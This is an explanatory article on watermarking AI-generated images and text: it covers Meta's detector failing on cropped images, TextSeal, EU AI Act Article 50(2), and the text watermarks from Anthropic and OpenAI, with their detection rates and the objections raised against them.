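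Meta said that the watermark would survive cropping, and Reuters tested this within days. The detector recognised all 40 original Muse images, according to the Reuters report carried by GDN Online. After Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping might destroy the signal. The sample is small, but cropping is common, and a failure rate this high is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that journalists and researchers have tested Meta's detector less than other companies' tools.

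### Why pixels hold a mark more easily than words

When Google introduced its text watermark, Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) reported that developers had found images much easier to watermark. OpenAI had also prioritized images and audio over text. Much of the difference comes from how many small changes can be made in each medium without people noticing.

A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million brightness values, each typically on a scale from 0 to 255. A watermark could raise or lower every value by 1, following a secret random pattern, and no viewer would notice. The detector multiplies each value by the matching +1 or −1 in the pattern and adds up the results. If the image's values typically vary by about 50 around their average, the watermark raises the total to about 35 standard deviations above the average for an unmarked image.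 By comparison, the 200-token passage that scored 260 under the Gumbel-max scheme was only about 4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

An image watermark can change a pixel's value by 1 out of 255, but text has no equally small change. A program that swaps words after generation, such as "grey" for "overcast", may alter the meaning. SynthID-Text therefore adds its watermark during generation, whereas a company can mark an image afterwards, without access to the model that made it. Text also has less room for a watermark, because a passage has only a few hundred tokens and many of them have no real alternative.

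People also alter images and text differently. They resize, compress and screenshot images, and developers can train a watermark to survive each of these changes. Rijo cites a test by Google's own researchers in which a version of the SynthID image watermark had a detection rate of 99.72% under the worst alteration they tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But rewriting an essay with another model replaces most of its tokens.

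The Reuters result shows that image watermarks also have weak points. In the simple scheme above, a third of the picture would still leave a signal of about 20 standard deviations, so Meta's detector probably didn't fail for lack of pixels. Cropping also moves the pattern, and a detector that can't locate the remaining piece within the original image will compare the wrong values. Siwei Lyu, a researcher quoted in University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026), said the effect of such changes depends on the watermark's design, though he had not evaluated Meta's tool.

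### TextSeal, Meta's text watermark

In May 2026 Meta's researchers published TextSeal, which builds on the Gumbel-max rule. TextSeal picks one of two keys at random for each token, so that a repeated prompt can get different answers. By default it picks the first key 90% of the time. The detector has no record of which key was used for each token, so it scores every token under both and combines the results. It can also run a small language model over the text to estimate where the generating model had several plausible next tokens, and give the tokens at those points more weight.

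Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal's detector for documents that mix human and AI writing. They tested it by inserting a watermarked passage of 400 tokens into unwatermarked Wikipedia text. A detector that scored only the whole document stopped finding the watermark when the document reached about 4,000 tokens. TextSeal's detector, which also searches for watermarked stretches, still found it at 12,000. It also worked when they split the passage into three pieces, but performed poorly with five.

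To test quality, Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 comparisons of watermarked and unwatermarked answers, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, with three raters for each pair. The result was a tie in 79% of them. The watermarked answer won 643 of the rest and the unwatermarked one won 620. A stricter test of whether any difference was below five percentage points succeeded overall and in every language except Arabic, where it narrowly failed.

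The watermark appeared to hurt performance only on code. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the model's score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at one setting, mostly because watermarked answers left out a line that loads a standard Python component. Sander and colleagues attribute the drop to chance because changing the random seed or the key produced differences of similar size.

Detection is still far from certain on short answers. In the five-language test, where answers averaged about 150 tokens, TextSeal caught 63.3% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Meta reports that TextSeal beats SynthID-Text, and Google reported that SynthID-Text beat Gumbel-max, but the two labs set up their comparisons differently. Google used 30 tournament rounds and its learned detector, while Meta generally gave SynthID-Text ten rounds and a plain statistical test. In one of Meta's experiments,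 on mathematical reasoning, SynthID-Text and ordinary Gumbel-max produced almost equally strong signals. TextSeal had a large lead there, but it used the extra weighting and the other two did not.

There is no evidence that any Meta product uses TextSeal. The researchers present it as suitable for large-scale use and have released the code, but their example of a deployed text watermark is the one in Gemini, not one in a Meta service. When Meta signed the EU's code on marking AI content, Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* mentioned the company's image detector but no text watermark.

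Meta may have a commercial reason to adopt it. Sander and colleagues distilled a larger, watermarked model into a small one by training the small model on the larger one's text, and found that the small model picked up a detectable trace of the watermark. SynthID-Text and Gumbel-max left traces too. A lab could use these traces to check whether a competitor had trained a model on its output without permission, and it wouldn't need to offer the public a detector to do so.

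## Anthropic and OpenAI watermark text under EU law in 2026

California left text out of its watermarking law, but the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark it since August 2026. Anthropic responded by watermarking Claude's text worldwide. Two months later OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT, which it applies by default only in the EU.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the Act (reproduced in full in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*) requires companies that provide systems generating "synthetic audio, image, video or text content" to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given its cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. The article doesn't prescribe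 a technique, and a watermark that people can remove with some effort may still satisfy it.

Systems that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter what the user put in, are exempt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the rule doesn't cover source code, short strings of characters or output that only machines read. For a coding tool, the rule therefore applies mainly to the prose it writes around the code. The rule also binds companies based outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

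Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published that July, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market before August. Newer systems had to comply from the start. Accounts of the law disagree about whether older systems had a grace period, but the official text clearly grants one.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The amendment also lets the AI Office impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its decisions.

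### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must show that its own method is adequate and may face more requests for information.

Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a layered approach that starts with digitally signed metadata. Free-form text needs only a watermark, or no watermark if it is under 200 tokens.

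The code also asks signatories to give users a detection tool, generally free of charge. But according to the law firm PLMJ, the code classes watermark detection in free-form text among the "less reliable mechanisms" and treats access to these separately. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their text detectors and present this as consistent with the code.

Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories, including itself and several other major model providers. Meta also signed. OpenAI announced its support in June and refers to its "commitments" under the code on one of its help pages.

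### Claude's watermark

Anthropic first disclosed the change in an update to its help centre, without saying how the watermark worked. On 14 August it explained that the watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google's tournament method, and adds nothing to the text. This ruled out two earlier guesses. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) recalls one, that Anthropic would hide invisible characters in the text. The blogger Sean Goedecke had raised the other in July, involving characters that look alike but have different codes. The watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation.

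Anthropic began with models launched on or after 2 August and added older ones over the following months. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks:

- **No stated exception for sampling settings:** Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5.
- **Reliable only at default sampling settings:** Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5.

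The settings are temperature, top_k and top_p. Top_k limits the model to a fixed number of its most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. If a developer changes any of these settings, text from the six older models may not reliably carry the watermark. This could explain why Desyatirikov found no sign of a watermark in Haiku 4.5, but only if his requests changed a setting.

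The watermark covers Anthropic's own apps, its coding tool Claude Code, its API, and supported models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Users cannot turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it has no "durable way to scope it by region". The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned this, arguing that Anthropic could in principle switch the watermark on only for EU users, because it is applied during text generation and needs no retraining. OpenAI's later plan suggests that a company can do this, at least in a consumer app. But the law also covers output used in the EU, so a filter based on the user's location would miss a report generated in Chicago and read by a client in Paris. Anthropic hasn't said whether "durable" refers to this problem, and it says it is still evaluating other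 approaches.

The detector is still in private preview for eligible organisations and selected business customers. Anthropic plans to widen access but has given no date. Anyone can already use Anthropic's free tool to check a file, such as an image from Claude, for signed metadata, but the public cannot yet check text for the watermark. Neither the August explanation nor the help page includes the detector's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

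### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents it as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, sets out who gets it:

- **ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool:** OpenAI said it would watermark text for "eligible" users in the EU, on free and paid plans alike, over the following weeks. It did not say what makes a user or a piece of text eligible.
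- **The API:** Customers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on for some models. It is off by default.
- **The detector:** Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and reveals nothing about the user or the prompt.

The API default leaves much of the decision to OpenAI's customers. A company that sells a chatbot in the EU under its own name is a provider under the Act, even if OpenAI supplies the model, so it must work out how to meet the marking rule. Anthropic also tells its business customers to assess their own obligations, but it has already watermarked the text they receive.

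OpenAI hasn't said whether textGrain will ever become the worldwide default, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). It also doesn't appear to have confirmed that the EU rollout is complete. On 6 November, the blog Timewell (2026) still described it as "EU-first, rolling out". OpenAI also promised to release the technology as open source and to add details to its technical report within weeks, but it seems to have done neither by early December, after the grace period had ended.

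### How well textGrain works

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has published detection rates. With a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Rijo reports that the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. OpenAI also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

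Editing the text reduces detection much more than shortening it does. According to Rijo's headline, detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. The headline gives no passage length, which matters because a longer passage would keep more of its signal after the same proportion of edits.

A fall of this size is plausible for a watermark that depends on short runs of tokens. In Aaronson's prototype, each piece of evidence came from a sequence of five tokens. If an editor changes one token in four at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%, so only about a quarter of the evidence remains. OpenAI may use sequences of a different length. Heavily rewriting one paragraph would also do less damage than changing words throughout the text.

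Even on unedited text, the reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the passages are watermarked. Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them are watermarked. At OpenAI's published rates, the detector finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If only 10 are watermarked, it finds 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the passages it flags have no watermark.

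| Watermarked passages in 1,000 | Length in tokens | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 200 | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 400 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 400 | 9 or 10 | 10 | 49% |

Doubling the length of the text hardly helps when watermarked text is rare, because most errors are false positives from the many unmarked passages. A stricter threshold helps more. If the detector's scores roughly follow a bell curve, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce detection at 200 tokens from 80% to about 53%. The detector would then find about 5 of 10 watermarked passages and wrongly flag 1 unmarked passage.

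This is still a large improvement on the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, though OpenAI tested that one on deliberately difficult texts. The watermark is off by default outside the EU, so the new detector would miss an essay that ChatGPT wrote for a student there.

### Other providers and open-weight models

Google was already watermarking Gemini's text when the law took effect, including text from the API, according to its developer forum. Microsoft, Mistral and xAI's treatment of text from their own models is harder to establish. Microsoft's cloud service passes on Claude's watermark, but Anthropic adds it. Timewell describes xAI's chatbot, Grok, as slower than its rivals to watermark text, which is weak evidence of what Grok does now. All three companies must comply with Article 50(2) if they offer systems that generate text in the EU.

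Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to watermark. In Claude and Gemini, the software that picks each token adds the watermark. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control how it picks tokens, so the developer can supply watermarking code but can't make them use it.

The Act places the marking duty on whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. A company that builds a writing assistant on a downloaded model and sells it in Europe would therefore have to mark the text itself. It could use Google's published code, or textGrain if that became open source. Neither tool would stop someone from using a model at home to write unmarked propaganda or coursework.

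### Objections and replies

Daring Fireball called Claude's watermark a "perversion of writing" because it lets something other than the writer's meaning influence the choice of words. Anthropic replied that the watermark only determines choices that would otherwise be random. It compared this to a game of Monopoly played with the digits of pi instead of a die. The game is just as random, but someone who knows the digits can later recognise it. The watermark also wouldn't lead Claude to write "nubilous", an obscure word for cloudy, where it would normally write "grey".

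This reply is largely convincing, because a writer who cares about the difference between "grey" and "overcast" has to check Claude's choice with or without a watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) also reported that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gave no figures, so the best public evidence is still Google's trial with Gemini users.

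*Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) objected that Claude's watermark can flag text the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. But a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label if an editor has reviewed it and someone takes responsibility for it.

Anthropic says that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words in a text to detect the watermark. That is reasonable, but many people ask Claude to do more than proofread. When Claude translates a report, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though someone else did the research and made the argument.

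The think tank CEPA warns that an employer, publisher or recruiter may treat a watermark as proof that a person didn't do the work. Anthropic says a watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and OpenAI says a watermark doesn't show whether a person contributed. These warnings are accurate, but people relied on OpenAI's 2023 classifier for serious decisions despite similar warnings. Restricting the detector to approved users limits the harm for now, but those users include educational organisations and journalists, whose decisions could do the most damage to someone's reputation.

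Claude's watermark is as vulnerable to rewriting as the earlier schemes, though Raschka points out that removing it may also make the text worse. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but says one could then question whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person rewrites every sentence by hand, but not if a second model does the rewriting, because the result is still AI-generated. OpenAI acknowledges the weakness more directly, saying that strong results under ideal conditions do not guarantee "reliable detection in everyday use".

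OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because it might miss watermarks or give false positives. But this also means that a student whose university accuses her because of a positive result can't run the test herself. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

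The approved researchers could fill part of this gap by measuring error rates on passages that the labs did not choose, but none appears to have published such a test of either company's detector. The figures for OpenAI's detector therefore come from OpenAI itself. The main outside evidence for Claude is Desyatirikov's experiment, which could not measure a detector's reliability.
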